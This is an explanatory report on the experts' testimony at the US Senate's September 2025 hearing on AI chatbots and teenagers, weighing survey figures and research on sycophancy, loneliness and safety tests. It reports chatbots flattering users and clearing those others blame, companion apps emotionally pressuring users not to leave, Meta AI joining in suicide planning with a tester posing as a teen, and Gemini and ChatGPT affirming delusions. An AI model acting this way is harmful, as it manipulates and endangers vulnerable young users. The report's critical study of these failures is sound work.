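# Expert testimony on AI companions and teenagers at the Senate's September 2025 chatbot hearing

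## The hearing, its two expert witnesses and the figures on teenage use

AI chatbots are programs that converse in ordinary language. OpenAI's ChatGPT answers questions and helps with homework, Character.AI offers invented characters, and Meta has built an assistant, Meta AI, into Instagram, WhatsApp and Facebook. Teenagers use all three, and some teenagers use them for company or comfort. By 2025 several American families had sued, alleging that a chatbot had drawn their child into self-harm or suicide. On 16 September 2025 the US Senate Judiciary Committee's Subcommittee on Crime and Counterterrorism heard evidence on the subject for a little under two hours. Josh Hawley, a Republican from Missouri, chaired the hearing, and Richard Durbin of Illinois was the senior Democrat.

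Hawley had already opened an investigation into Meta in August, after reports that the company's chatbots held "romantic" and "sensual" exchanges with children, according to *ICYMI* (2025), a press release from the Office of Senator Josh Hawley. The day before the hearing, Keesing and Sunderland (2025) noted in *Critical Questions for Congress in Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots* that the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, had just begun an inquiry into seven chatbot providers, that a California bill on suicidal talk by minors awaited the governor's signature, and that a court had let one family's product-liability claims go forward.

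Three parents spoke first. Their accounts are in the Senate Judiciary Committee's official transcript, *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots* (2025). Megan Garcia's son Sewell Setzer III died by suicide at 14, after months of romantic and sexual conversation with Character.AI chatbots. Matthew Raine's son Adam died by suicide at 16, and his father said ChatGPT had coached him towards it for months. A mother from Texas testified as Jane Doe. Her son began cutting himself while he was using Character.AI, and was living in a residential treatment centre at the time of the hearing. All three families had sued.

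The other two witnesses were there to show that these families were not exceptions. Robbie Torney runs the AI programmes at Common Sense Media, a non-profit organisation that rates media and technology for parents and teachers and campaigns for children's safety online. He presented national polling and tests in which his colleagues, working with Stanford Medicine's Brainstorm Lab, posed as teenagers and talked to chatbots. Mitch Prinstein is chief of psychology at the American Psychological Association (APA), which represents more than 173,000 psychologists, students and affiliates. He had testified to the full Judiciary Committee about social media in 2023. This time he argued from developmental psychology, drawing on what researchers know about the adolescent brain and how much teenagers need friendships with other people. *Written Testimony of Mitchell J. Prinstein* (Prinstein, 2025)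 and his spoken remarks also covered AI toys for toddlers, deepfakes and bias.

Hawley said he had invited the companies and had asked Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, to come or send someone, but nobody from Meta came. No expert on the panel defended the industry or questioned the scale of the harm. All seven senators who attended sympathised with the witnesses, so nobody at the hearing challenged the statistics.

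### What counts as an AI companion

Torney (2025), in *Written Testimony of Robbie Torney*, defined AI companions as chatbots whose primary purpose is to meet social needs such as companionship, romance or mental health support. Character.AI fits that description by design. He also counted general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT when people use them for emotional or mental health support, regardless of what their makers intended.

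There is a good reason to define companions this broadly. Adam Raine began using ChatGPT for homework help, and a definition limited to purpose-built companion apps would exclude his case. But the broad definition makes use harder to measure. A pollster can ask a teenager whether she has Character.AI on her phone and get a fairly clear answer. To count companions in Torney's sense, the pollster has to find out what she talks to ChatGPT about and trust her to classify her own conversations correctly.

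### Three in four teenagers

Torney and Prinstein, the two expert witnesses, took their figures on teenage use from the same survey, so neither figure independently supports the other. Torney wrote that 72% of teenagers had used AI companions and that over half used them regularly. In his spoken testimony, he said "three in four". Prinstein's written statement said that over 50% of young people interact with chatbots at least a few times a month. His footnote cites Common Sense Media's *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* (2025), the press release for the survey Torney cited. Prinstein dated the release to May 2024, but it came out in July 2025.

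Robb and Mann (2025) report that survey in *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs*. NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, questioned 1,060 teenagers aged 13 to 17 for them between 30 April and 14 May 2025. Of these, 719 came from a panel that NORC recruits by sampling households at random, and 341 from a commercial panel that people choose to join. NORC weighted the combined answers to match the national population, and the margin of error is plus or minus 4.2 percentage points. The sample is respectable for a survey of teenagers, but there is a problem with the 72% figure because of what the teenagers thought the question was about.

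Respondents first read a definition of AI companions as "like digital friends or characters" that they could text or talk with at any time, built for conversations that feel personal and meaningful. The examples of use included talking through feelings and role-playing with fictional characters, but also chatting about "your day, interests, or anything on your mind". The definition listed Character.AI and Replika, and included a note that using ChatGPT or Claude as a companion could count. It excluded homework helpers, image generators and voice assistants that just answer questions. Respondents then answered the question "How often do you interact with AI companions?"

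The 72% includes every teenager who gave any answer other than "never". The 52% whom Torney described as regular users include the 13% of teenagers who used companions daily, the 21% who used them a few times a week, and the roughly 18% who used them only a few times a month.

Robb and Mann warn in their list of limitations that some respondents may have confused general AI use, such as ChatGPT for homework, with companion use, "potentially inflating usage statistics". They also warn that teenagers may under-report habits they think look bad, which would lower the figure. Answers to another question in the survey suggest that inflation is the bigger problem. Asked how they use or view AI companions, 46% of teenagers chose "as a tool or program", while only 33% chose any of the social uses: conversation practice (18%), emotional or mental health support (12%), role-play (12%), a friend or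 best friend (9%), and romance or flirting (8%). They could choose several answers. Since Torney defined companions by the social need they serve, 33% fits his definition much better than 72% does. Torney left the one-in-three figure out of his spoken statement, though Common Sense Media had also included it in its press release. His spoken statement also left out the finding that 80% of companion users said they spent more time with friends than with companions, while 6% said they spent less.

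Later polling supports the same conclusion. The Pew Research Center, a non-partisan polling organisation, surveyed 1,458 teenagers aged 13 to 17 from 25 September to 9 October 2025, starting nine days after the hearing. *Teens, Social Media and AI Chatbots 2025* (Faverio and Sidoti, 2025) reported that 64% used chatbots, and that about three in ten of all teenagers did so daily. Pew asked whether they ever use an AI chatbot "like ChatGPT, Copilot or Character.ai" (Pew Research Center, 2025). That question covers use for any purpose, including homework, so its figure should be at least as high as one for companions alone, yet it is eight points lower than the 72% Common Sense Media found for companions in the spring. Sampling error alone would not easily produce a gap that large between surveys of this size, though some teenagers may have taken "ever use" as a question about habit. Even allowing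 for that, the 72% can be right in Torney's sense only if practically every teenager who uses a chatbot uses it for company. It is far more likely that many of them were counting ordinary use.

Pew also asked teenagers what they had used chatbots for. In *How Teens Use and View AI*, McClain, Anderson and colleagues (2026) report that 57% had used them to search for information, 54% for schoolwork, 16% for casual conversation and 12% for emotional support or advice. In Robb and Mann's survey, 12% also chose emotional or mental health support, and this agreement makes the figure more credible than either survey would alone.

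Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), the newest national survey, reports higher figures than Pew's 12%. The polling firm SSRS asked 1,204 children aged 9 to 17 in March 2026 how often they used AI for a list of purposes. Among those who used AI, 37% had discussed their feelings or personal problems with it. The share was 39% at ages 13 to 15 and 48% at 16 and 17, which works out to about 35% and 44% of all teenagers in those age groups. Growth over the winter may explain part of the gap with Pew, and so may the wording, because it is easier to say yes to having discussed a problem than to having sought emotional support. Much of this use was infrequent. Of the children who used AI, 14% discussed such things with it less than once a month and only 5% did so daily. When SSRS asked children whom they would turn to first about their feelings, 5% chose a chatbot.

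| Survey | Fieldwork and ages | What the young people reported | Share of all surveyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robb and Mann | April–May 2025, 13–17 | Any interaction with an "AI companion" | 72% |
| | | Social interaction or relationships | 33% |
| | | Emotional or mental health support | 12% |
| McClain and colleagues | September–October 2025, 13–17 | Any chatbot use | 64% |
| | | Casual conversation | 16% |
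| | | Emotional support or advice | 12% |
| Common Sense Media | March 2026, 9–17 | Any chatbot use | 67% |
| | | Discussing feelings or personal problems | about 32% |

Somewhere between one in eight and two in five teenagers use AI in the way that worried the witnesses, depending on the question asked. That is a very large number of children, though well short of three in four.

### The 37% of parents

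Torney told the hearing in one sentence that three in four teenagers already use AI companions and that only 37% of parents know their kids are using AI. The second figure does not measure the use of companions. In his written statement, he attributes it to *The Dawn of the AI Era* (Madden, Calvin and colleagues, 2024), another Common Sense Media study. The polling firm Ipsos carried out the survey for that study in spring 2024, questioning 1,045 parents and, for each parent, one of their teenagers aged 13 to 18.

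It covered generative AI, meaning software that produces text, images or video on request. Seventy per cent of the teenagers had used at least one form of it, including search engines that show AI-written results. Madden and colleagues looked at whether the parents of these 763 teenagers said that, to their knowledge, their child had ever used generative AI. Of these parents, who do not represent all parents in the survey, 37% said yes, 23% wrongly said no and 39% were not sure. The 63% who did not say yes would include parents unaware that their child had seen an AI search summary as well as parents unaware of a romantic relationship with a chatbot.

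Common Sense Media's 2024 press release, *New Report Shows Students Are Embracing Artificial Intelligence*, had stated all this correctly. In writing, Torney correctly gave the 37% as a share of "their parents", meaning the parents of teenagers who used AI, but he wrote that seven in ten teenagers used "AI chatbots", when the 2024 figure for chatbots was 51%. When he spoke, he also left out that the 37% applied only to those parents. Durbin asked him to repeat both numbers, and then asked what signs should tell a caring parent "that that's happening". Senator Katie Britt of Alabama later combined the two figures, saying that three out of four children were "utilizing this" and "only 37 percent of parents are aware".

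Parents may well know even less about teenagers' use of AI companions than about their use of AI in general, since teenagers have more reason to hide it. But Madden and colleagues did not ask parents about companion use. The closest they came was asking teenagers, and 15% of those who used generative AI said they had used it to keep them company.

The 37% figure was also becoming outdated by September 2025. *What parents say about their teen's AI use* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) reports that in Pew's survey that autumn, 51% of parents said their teenager used chatbots, 18% said they didn't, and about three in ten were unsure. Among teenagers, 64% reported using them. The 51% is a share of all parents, so it isn't directly comparable with the 37%. If every parent who said yes was right, about four in five parents of chatbot users knew about the use; wrong guesses would lower that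 share. Pew's figures do support the claim that many parents have a blind spot. Roughly four in ten had never talked to their teenager about chatbots, and only 18% were comfortable with their child getting emotional support from one.

### The 40% of apps

Prinstein's own statistic had the weakest support. He wrote that AI companionship apps account for over 40% of the AI apps children use, citing an unpublished manuscript by Anne Maheux and colleagues at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill. He called the data preliminary and warned in another footnote that several of his sources were preprints or still under review. But senators had no published paper in which to check how the researchers collected the data or which apps they classed as companions.

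The 40% figure describes apps, so it does not show that 40% of children use a companion or that companions take up 40% of children's time with AI. Prinstein did not explain whether it was a share of app titles, installations or something else. If it was a share of titles, many companion apps with few users each could make up 40% of the list while most children used ChatGPT instead.

Britt cited the number in her questions but left out the word "preliminary". According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript, she told Prinstein he had stated that "40 percent of AI apps are used by children", then added "or some form of an AI companion app". The "or" may be a stenographer's error for "are", but as printed her claim is a different one, about how many AI apps have child users. Prinstein answered her question about friendship and did not dispute the number.

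Pew's figures by product suggest that the share of apps that are companions can be very different from the share of teenagers who use them. Gallagher (2025), in *AI Chatbots & Teen Social Emotional Skills*, reports from the autumn 2025 survey that 59% of teenagers used ChatGPT, 23% Google's Gemini and 20% Meta AI. Character.AI, the best-known companion app, reached 14% of teenagers from lower- and middle-income homes and a smaller share of those from better-off homes. Counting apps can also understate how many teenagers turn to AI for companionship, because a teenager who confides in ChatGPT, as Adam Raine did, isn't using a companion app.

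## How agreeable chatbots could make teenagers dependent

Most teenagers who talk to a chatbot about their feelings do so only now and then. The two experts, Torney and Prinstein, feared for similar reasons that for some of them the habit would grow until it replaced their friendships. Torney told senators that chatbots offer teenagers unlimited praise at an age when they badly want it. Prinstein added that the habit can reinforce itself, because a teenager who turns to a chatbot misses practice that would make dealing with people easier.

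### The loop in an ordinary quarrel

Suppose Maya is 15, an age when approval is unusually rewarding and self-control is still developing. She cancels on her friend Leah at the last minute to go to a party, and Leah stops answering her messages. That evening Maya tells a chatbot, which replies that her choice was understandable, says it hates to see her hurt, and asks what Leah did next. Maya feels better and keeps typing until midnight.

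Ringing Leah would have been less pleasant, and Maya would probably have had to apologise, but she would have learned something about how to do it. If she takes every quarrel to the chatbot for a year, she gets less of that practice than her classmates. Her next quarrel goes worse, and she goes back to the chatbot to recover.

Prinstein cited no study that followed teenagers through this whole loop. He and Torney supported its parts with separate evidence, little of which came from teenagers using chatbots.

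| Step | What the witnesses cited | Whom or what it concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Approval becomes more rewarding before self-control matures | Research on brain development and social media "likes" | Teenagers, but not chatbots |
| The chatbot agrees with the user | A test of eight language models | Model outputs |
| The chatbot claims feelings or a human life | Common Sense Media's tests and a survey of AI deception | Model outputs |
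| The teenager keeps talking | A newspaper article and a chart of app engagement | App users in general |
| Time with people and practice at disagreement are lost | Research on friendship and a handbook chapter on resolving conflict | Children and teenagers, but not chatbots |
| Loneliness and companion use go together | An unpublished manuscript | Young adults, according to its title |

### Why teenagers might be more susceptible

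Prinstein testified that the brain regions beneath the cortex that respond to attention and positive feedback mature quickly at the start of puberty, but the prefrontal cortex, which handles impulse control and planning, does not fully mature until the mid-twenties. He described the years between as "all gas pedal and weak brakes".

The research Prinstein cited for this argument concerns adolescents, including their responses to likes on social media, but those likes come from other teenagers. A chatbot's praise takes no effort and goes to everyone, so a teenager might discount it. If his argument is right, chatbots should affect teenagers more than adults, but neither witness cited a study comparing the two groups' responses to the same chatbot. The argument also isn't specific to people under 18, since Prinstein defines adolescence as about ages 10 to 25.

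*I am here for you* (2025), a study of adolescents, reports that chatbots with a relational manner appeal especially to those who are socially and emotionally vulnerable. This fits the start of the loop and suggests that these teenagers may be most at risk, though a teenager can find a chatbot appealing without becoming dependent on it.

### How much chatbots agree

To support his claim about agreeableness, Prinstein cited *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025), which measures "social sycophancy", a model's tendency to protect the user's self-image. Earlier tests mostly checked whether a model would go along with a false statement of fact, but social sycophancy can occur even when there is no fact to get wrong.

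The researchers put 3,027 requests for personal advice to eight models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, and compared the replies with answers written by people. GPT-4o also labelled the replies, and three human annotators checked a sample of 750 labels. On average, the models offered emotional validation in 76% of replies, compared with 22% for people. They accepted the user's framing in 90% of replies, compared with 60% for people, and used hedged or indirect language in 87%, compared with 20% for people. The models suggested only ways of coping or thinking differently, which would leave the user's situation unchanged, in 53% of replies, compared with 17% for people.

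The team then used 4,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. In half of the posts, the forum had judged that the writer was. The models cleared those writers 42% of the time on average, with rates for individual models ranging from 18% to 65%.

The Reddit result is more telling than the advice result, because much of what the advice test counts as sycophancy is ordinary tact. A school counsellor might also begin by telling Maya that her feelings made sense. Clearing someone whom other people blame is more questionable, even if Reddit voters are an imperfect standard. In both tests, the researchers measured what the models wrote. Prinstein cited the paper when calling relationships with chatbots "obsequious, deceptive, factually inaccurate, yet disproportionally powerful for teens", but it supports only "obsequious".

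Later work confirms that the behaviour is common. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models and found that they endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The models also endorsed 47% of statements describing harmful or dishonest acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature.

It is harder to say how much agreement teenagers get from chatbots. Researchers mostly test models through the interfaces that software developers use, while teenagers use the apps, and *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) reports that sycophancy can differ between the two. Researchers also disagree about its cause. Cheng and colleagues found that the human preference data used in training rewards sycophantic answers. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) applies their measure to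 three families of models at successive stages of training and contests that explanation.

### Whether agreement keeps people talking

In their 2026 paper, Cheng and colleagues also ran three experiments with 2,405 American adults, one of which resembles Maya's quarrel. Eight hundred people discussed a past conflict from their own lives in an eight-turn chat, half with a model that endorsed their actions and half with one that disapproved. Those who got endorsement were about 25% more convinced that they had been right and 10% less willing to make amends. They were also 13% more inclined to return to the model with similar problems.

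So people like being agreed with and say they would return for more. But the participants' average age was 38, and an intention to return after one chat is much weaker than dependence, despite the paper's title. The experiment also had no neutral chatbot, so the disapproving one may account for part of the difference. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) compared an agreeable chatbot with a neutral one in a single conversation about a conflict. The agreeable one did not make people blame the other person more or make them worse at seeing the other side.

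Both witnesses thought chatbots also keep teenagers engaged by seeming human. Torney said AI companions frequently claim to be real, to have feelings, and to eat or sleep. Prinstein gave the example of a chatbot writing "hold on, my parents are calling me to dinner", and complained that most platforms rarely remind teenagers that they are talking to a program.

Reminders may do less than he hoped. In another experiment, Cheng and colleagues told some people that a reply came from an AI and others that it came from a person. People trusted the reply less when told it came from an AI, but its agreement swayed them just as much. Warm, human-like wording did not significantly change their judgements or their wish to return. However, these adults read only one reply, and a character that chats about its family every evening for months could affect a user more.

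The best evidence that companion apps are built to keep people talking came after the hearing. In November 2025, the psychiatrist Marlynn Wei told a House subcommittee in her testimony, *Innovation with Integrity*, about a study led by Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School. Five of the six companion apps studied used emotional manipulation when users tried to say goodbye, with lines such as "You're leaving me already?" These tactics raised engagement 14-fold, and people stayed out of curiosity and anger, not enjoyment. The study supports Torney's claim that companies engineer companions for engagement, but the mechanism is different from sycophancy, so an app could stop flattering its users and still make it hard for them to leave.

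In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) tested whether three weeks with a companion chatbot would help or harm people's social lives. They randomly assigned 183 people either to chat with a companion daily or to play word games. Four weeks after the trial ended, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion, according to a summary in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026). People assigned to a companion may get less attached than people who seek one out, but the result counts against the idea that companions are habit-forming for everyone who tries them.

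### Time with friends and practice at disagreement

Prinstein wrote that every hour a teenager spends talking to a chatbot is an hour not spent developing social skills with other humans. That is true, but chatbots take away that practice only if the teenager would otherwise have spent the hour with people, rather than watching television or scrolling. The long-term research he cited links success with friends in adolescence to better mental health, higher pay and longer life. This is good reason to worry about anything that displaces friendship, but the research doesn't show that chatbots displace it. Few of the companion users in Robb and Mann's survey spent more time with AI companions than with friends.

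His subtler point, about disagreement, has held up better. He argued that minor conflict teaches empathy and compromise, and that a chatbot that never disagrees offers no practice at it. Ibrahim and colleagues tested a related idea on 1,364 American adults over three weeks. They assigned people to an agreeable, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations with it about personal dilemmas. The researchers chose dilemmas where uncritical support could do some harm.

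The people who had talked to the agreeable chatbot saw others just as much as those who had talked to the neutral one, but were slightly less satisfied with their real social interactions, rating them 5.51 out of 7, against 5.70. They were also almost as inclined to take personal problems to the chatbot as to close friends and family. In a separate experiment, a single conversation with an agreeable chatbot made people expect to need more effort to be understood by someone close to them. They also felt less need to discuss the problem further.

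If teenagers respond in the same way, Maya would keep seeing Leah but find that it takes more effort than talking to the chatbot. The effects were small, and the researchers had registered satisfaction as an exploratory measure, but this is still the best experimental support for the middle of the loop. It also shows that many adults like agreement too. When 500 adults tried all three kinds of chatbot without labels, 55% chose to continue with the agreeable one.

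Time spent with people may take longer than three weeks to fall. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) describes a survey of 1,182 Character.AI users, 439 of whom responded again about a year later. Sustained companionship with chatbots predicted less interaction with people and, through that, lower well-being, which fits the displacement Prinstein described. But nearly two-thirds of the sample had dropped out by the second survey, and users chose their own habits, so something else in their lives could have driven both changes.

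### Do companions make people more or less lonely?

The witnesses differed most sharply over loneliness. Prinstein acknowledged that companions may briefly ease it in adults. Torney wrote that companies describe companions as mental health tools and claim they can reduce loneliness and provide emotional support. He called this "false and dangerous". His footnote to the companies' claim cites an academic working paper that found companions reduce loneliness.

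In the main experiment of *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024), adults spent 15 minutes chatting with an AI companion, chatting with a stranger, watching YouTube or doing nothing. On the researchers' scale, average loneliness fell from 33.5 to 26.8 among those who talked to the AI and from 38.4 to 31.3 among those who talked to a person. It did not change significantly among those who watched YouTube, and it rose among those who did nothing. The participants' average age was 41, and only 54 were in the AI group. The researchers excluded about half of their recruits for failing comprehension checks, though the results held when they added back those who had failed the question responsible for the exclusions.

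In a further week-long experiment, loneliness fell among people using the companion, but also in the comparison group. The published version, *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026), uses the more cautious phrase "momentary reductions". In another experiment, the team compared the companion with a chatbot that showed no empathy and found that people felt less lonely mainly because the companion made them feel heard.

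Torney was therefore wrong to call the loneliness claim false without qualification. It is true for adults over a 15-minute period. His evidence instead concerned how chatbots respond to teenagers who show signs of mental illness, and a product can comfort a lonely adult and still fail a child in crisis. Brief relief is also a necessary part of the loop, in which Maya goes back to the chatbot because it helped her last time.

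Prinstein also said that companion use ultimately makes loneliness worse, and that "cross-sectional research with adolescents" consistently links it to loneliness and poorer mental health. In a cross-sectional study, researchers question people only once, so they can't tell whether companions made teenagers lonelier, lonely teenagers sought out companions, or something else, such as bullying or a change of school, caused both. Prinstein's only reference for the passage was *GenAI in the Lives of Young Adults*, a manuscript by Anne Maheux and two colleagues. He listed it as unpublished, like the manuscript behind his figure for companion apps.

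Surveying the same people repeatedly at least shows which change came first. For *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, published in 2026, Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn surveyed 2,149 adults up to four times over a year, according to Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*. People who felt more emotionally isolated used chatbots more for social purposes four months later, and people who increased their use later felt more isolated. This is the cycle Prinstein described, though in adults averaging 40 years old. On a broader measure of social connection, people who felt disconnected later used chatbots more, but chatbot use did not predict feeling more disconnected later. Folk and Dunn called their analysis exploratory and urged caution.

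*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger randomised trial, which assigned 981 people for four weeks to text or voice and to personal or impersonal conversation. Neither the kind of chatbot nor the kind of conversation made a significant difference to loneliness, time with people, emotional dependence or problematic use. Participants who chose to spend more time with the chatbot each day were lonelier and more dependent, but again it is unclear which caused which. Everyone in the trial used a chatbot, so it could not compare users with non-users.

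The harm may fall mainly on people who are already isolated. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports lower well-being among companion users who had small social networks and sought emotional support from the chatbot, though this evidence is also correlational.

Few of these studies included anyone under 18. *Adolescents & Anthropomorphic AI* (2026), a review of the evidence, cautions that findings about dependence in young adults "do not automatically generalize to adolescents". *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026) comes closer to teenagers' own experience by analyzing Reddit discussions relevant to them. These discussions include accounts of emotional support and practice for real relationships, as well as attachment, dependence and withdrawal from people. Forum posts can show that these experiences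 occur, but they can't establish how common they are.

A small trial that Wei described to the House subcommittee also found a benefit. It involved 30 autistic adolescents and adults, and those who practised with a specialised chatbot became better at responding with empathy in conversation. That chatbot was designed to teach a social skill, so we can infer little about Character.AI from the result. But it does show that time with a machine need not come at the expense of social skills.

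### Whether young people trust chatbots over their parents

Prinstein wrote, in bold type, that emerging research suggests children and adolescents are more likely to confide in AI than in trusted adults, and more likely to trust information from AI than from parents and teachers. If so, parents would have little chance of interrupting the loop.

He cited two works. One, by Maes, Maheux and Telzer, is about adolescents' social media use and mental health. The other, by Masten and Cicchetti, advises parents and early childhood educators and appears in a collection on the first eight years of life. Neither title mentions AI or trust, and a work on early childhood is an odd source for a claim about adolescents.

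Other evidence points against the claim, at least in its general form. Few children in Common Sense Media's 2026 survey would turn first to a chatbot about their feelings, and adults in experiments by Cheng and colleagues trusted advice more when they believed a person had written it. A narrower version is easier to defend. Ibrahim and colleagues cite surveys in which many young people find it easier to discuss mental health with a chatbot than with a doctor or psychologist, though that doesn't mean they trust the chatbot more.

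### The warning signs and the missing studies

Senator Adam Schiff of California asked in writing how parents could recognise over-reliance. Prinstein (2025), in *Questions for the Record for Mitch Prinstein*, gave four signs:

- withdrawal from friends, family and social hobbies
- a growing preference for the chatbot, especially after a quarrel
- trouble with empathy, compromise or conflict in real relationships
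- more loneliness or distress despite heavy chatbot use

He offered these four signs from a clinical perspective and cited no study that had tested them. A depressed or bullied teenager who never uses a chatbot could show three of them. Turning to the chatbot after a quarrel is the most specific sign but the hardest for a parent to see. Prinstein suggested that developers could look for related patterns in their data, such as sessions lasting hours, late-night use and repeated requests for reassurance.

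When Senator Chris Coons of Delaware asked what research was most needed, Prinstein proposed, among other things, an experiment on the part of the loop with the least direct evidence. Researchers would compare how adolescents handle a disagreement with a person and with an agreeable chatbot, then measure their problem-solving and emotional control. The experiment would measure teenagers' skills, whereas most existing studies ask people how they feel. It would also need a group whose chatbot argued back, to separate the effect of agreement from the effect of talking to a machine.

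Prinstein's highest research priority was to follow varied groups of children and adolescents into adulthood, recording their chatbot use, social competence, relationships, anxiety, depression and loneliness. With users' consent, researchers would link companies' usage records to surveys or health records. He called such research the only way to get from "theory-based predictions" to hard evidence. Children who were 14 when the hearing took place will not turn 25 until about 2036, but Prinstein had already told senators that "we don't need to wait for long-term studies to act".

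## How chatbots handled self-harm and mental illness in tests

Researchers can test in an afternoon how a chatbot replies to a 14-year-old who mentions suicide, whereas studies that follow children into adulthood take years. Torney based most of his testimony on such tests, which his organisation calls risk assessments.

### Posing as a teenager

Common Sense Media's staff open accounts with a teenager's age, turn on whatever protections the product offers minors, and write to the chatbot as a teenager might. Common Sense Media's *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (2025), published two months after the hearing, gives the fullest account of their method at the time. Psychiatrists at Stanford Medicine's Brainstorm Lab helped test the chatbots, and the scenarios drew on their experience treating patients.

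In some tests, the tester sent one plain statement, such as that they were thinking about suicide, and the chatbot replied once. In others, the symptoms emerged over many messages as the tester hinted, changed the subject, or insisted that nothing was wrong. The team then considered whether the person writing could be in danger, and what reasonable steps the chatbot should take to prevent harm. A good reply recognised the warning signs, gave crisis contacts where necessary and pointed the teenager to professional care, without sounding cold.

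Scripted teenage users let researchers test chatbots without exposing a suicidal child to an untested product. But someone has to decide which replies are good enough, so a percentage from such a test means little without the scoring rule.

### One in five conversations

Torney wrote that when testers' prompts to Meta AI clearly contained suicide or self-harm content, the chatbot intervened appropriately in only about one in five conversations. In the worst cases, it joined in planning a suicide with a tester posing as a teenager.

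Torney did not give the number of conversations or the rule for calling an intervention appropriate. The web version of the August 2025 assessment, Common Sense Media's *Meta AI*, omits both, along with the one-in-five figure. Without the number of conversations, nobody can compute a margin of error. Two appropriate interventions in 10 conversations would be compatible with a true rate of about 3% to 56%, while 20 in 100 would narrow the range to about 13% to 29%.

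One of Torney's examples suggests how the replies were scored. A tester told Meta AI that they intended to die immediately, and it replied that they had to talk to someone. Torney counted this as a failure because the reply included no crisis resources. That is a reasonable standard, since a helpline number is easy to include, but a scorer who accepted any push towards human help would have reported a higher pass rate.

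Meta AI also brought up suicide plans unprompted in later conversations, according to Torney. The product stores details about each user to personalise future chats. Common Sense Media published the stored memory of one test account, which repeatedly mentioned the user's weight and hunger but also included ordinary facts, such as that she was shy and new at school. One account isn't enough to tell how typical this is, but it shows how personalisation could lead a chatbot to bring up a subject that a teenager had dropped.

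Torney told senators that journalists at *The Washington Post* had independently verified this trait and many other findings. The *Post*'s Geoffrey Fowler described his own tests more cautiously, in an article that the AI Incident Database quotes. When he bluntly mentioned suicide or self-harm, Meta AI often shut down the conversation and sometimes gave a helpline number. But he got dangerous advice about eating disorders. Fowler noted that his conversations were shorter and less realistic than Common Sense Media's, so his results don't refute the one-in-five figure, though they don't confirm it. The two results may agree if Common Sense Media counted a conversation that ended without a helpline number as a failure.

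Common Sense Media gave Meta its findings two business days before publishing them. Torney said that only Meta's crisis communications team got in touch, not its safety staff. According to him, Meta repeatedly said it had fixed the problems, but his colleagues were still getting harmful answers the night before the hearing. A few new failures can show that a problem persists, but not whether it has become less common.

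### Chatbots that affirmed delusions

Torney's other main examples concerned psychosis, in which a person loses touch with reality and may hear voices or hold false beliefs that others can't talk them out of. Testers described such symptoms to the teen version of Google's Gemini and to ChatGPT 5.

The Gemini tester claimed to have built a tool that predicted the future and to be receiving messages nobody else got. Gemini asked how the tool worked and called the experience "truly remarkable". Torney wrote that the tester had first supplied all the criteria for brief psychotic disorder, a diagnosis in the American psychiatric manual. Common Sense Media reprinted the conversation in November but said only that the symptoms appeared in the criteria for psychotic disorders. This wording is safer because a diagnosis also depends on how long symptoms last and whether something else explains them.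 The printed extract opens with the tester telling Gemini "you're right i need to forget about it", so Gemini may have given better advice earlier.

ChatGPT 5 agreed with its tester's claim to be a hero. When she described a council of shadowy gods who advised her day and night, it called the connection sacred. Torney wrote that it then encouraged distrust of the tester's family, but the transcript is more mixed. ChatGPT asked whether she had talked to her mother about the council, and suggested that her mother might simply not understand. When the tester said her mother didn't get her, "but you do", ChatGPT replied that it was glad she felt that way.

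Both conversations would have encouraged a person who believed these things. But each is a single example, and Torney did not report how many similar conversations had gone well.

### Why the safeguards failed

The first of Torney's four explanations was that developers train chatbots on text from across the internet, including forums that encourage suicide and eating disorders. This explains how a chatbot can produce such material, but the same chatbot often responds correctly to a suicidal message, so something else must determine which reply a teenager gets.

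Torney's second explanation was that companies reward agreement and engagement. In his written answers to senators, *Questions for the Record for Robbie Torney* (2025), he argued that a system built to maximise engagement will keep discussing suicide because ending the conversation would reduce engagement, while an agreeable one will validate disordered thinking because disagreement is less pleasant. The psychosis conversations fit his claim about agreement, and researchers have also measured chatbots' tendency to agree directly. His claim about engagement is harder to check, because testers can see that replies end with a question but not whether the company trained the model to prolong conversations. Torney therefore asked for companies to disclose such design goals.

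Third, he said that safety features often work only when users state their intentions or symptoms outright. The November assessment of ChatGPT, Gemini, Meta AI and Anthropic's Claude supports this claim. All four handled explicit statements about suicide and self-harm much better than earlier versions had, but they did worse when testers only hinted at a problem. Meta AI recognised one tester's description as a possible eating disorder, then dropped the idea as soon as the tester blamed an upset stomach.

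Torney's last explanation was that guardrails weaken as a conversation gets longer, because its history pushes safety instructions out of the model's "working memory". Three weeks before the hearing, OpenAI had conceded in *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of the model's safety training can degrade over long ones. Torney cited the statement for the company's plans to involve families in a crisis, not for this concession.

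His account of the mechanism is only partly right. A chatbot rereads the conversation each time it replies, up to a fixed limit, and material beyond that limit drops out. But a company can keep its safety instructions in place and discard old messages instead. Much of a model's caution also comes from training, which changes the model itself and so isn't lost when old messages are discarded. Instructions can also lose influence while they are still in memory. *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) found that two older models drifted from their opening instructions within eight rounds of conversation, and linked this to the models giving those instructions less weight over time.

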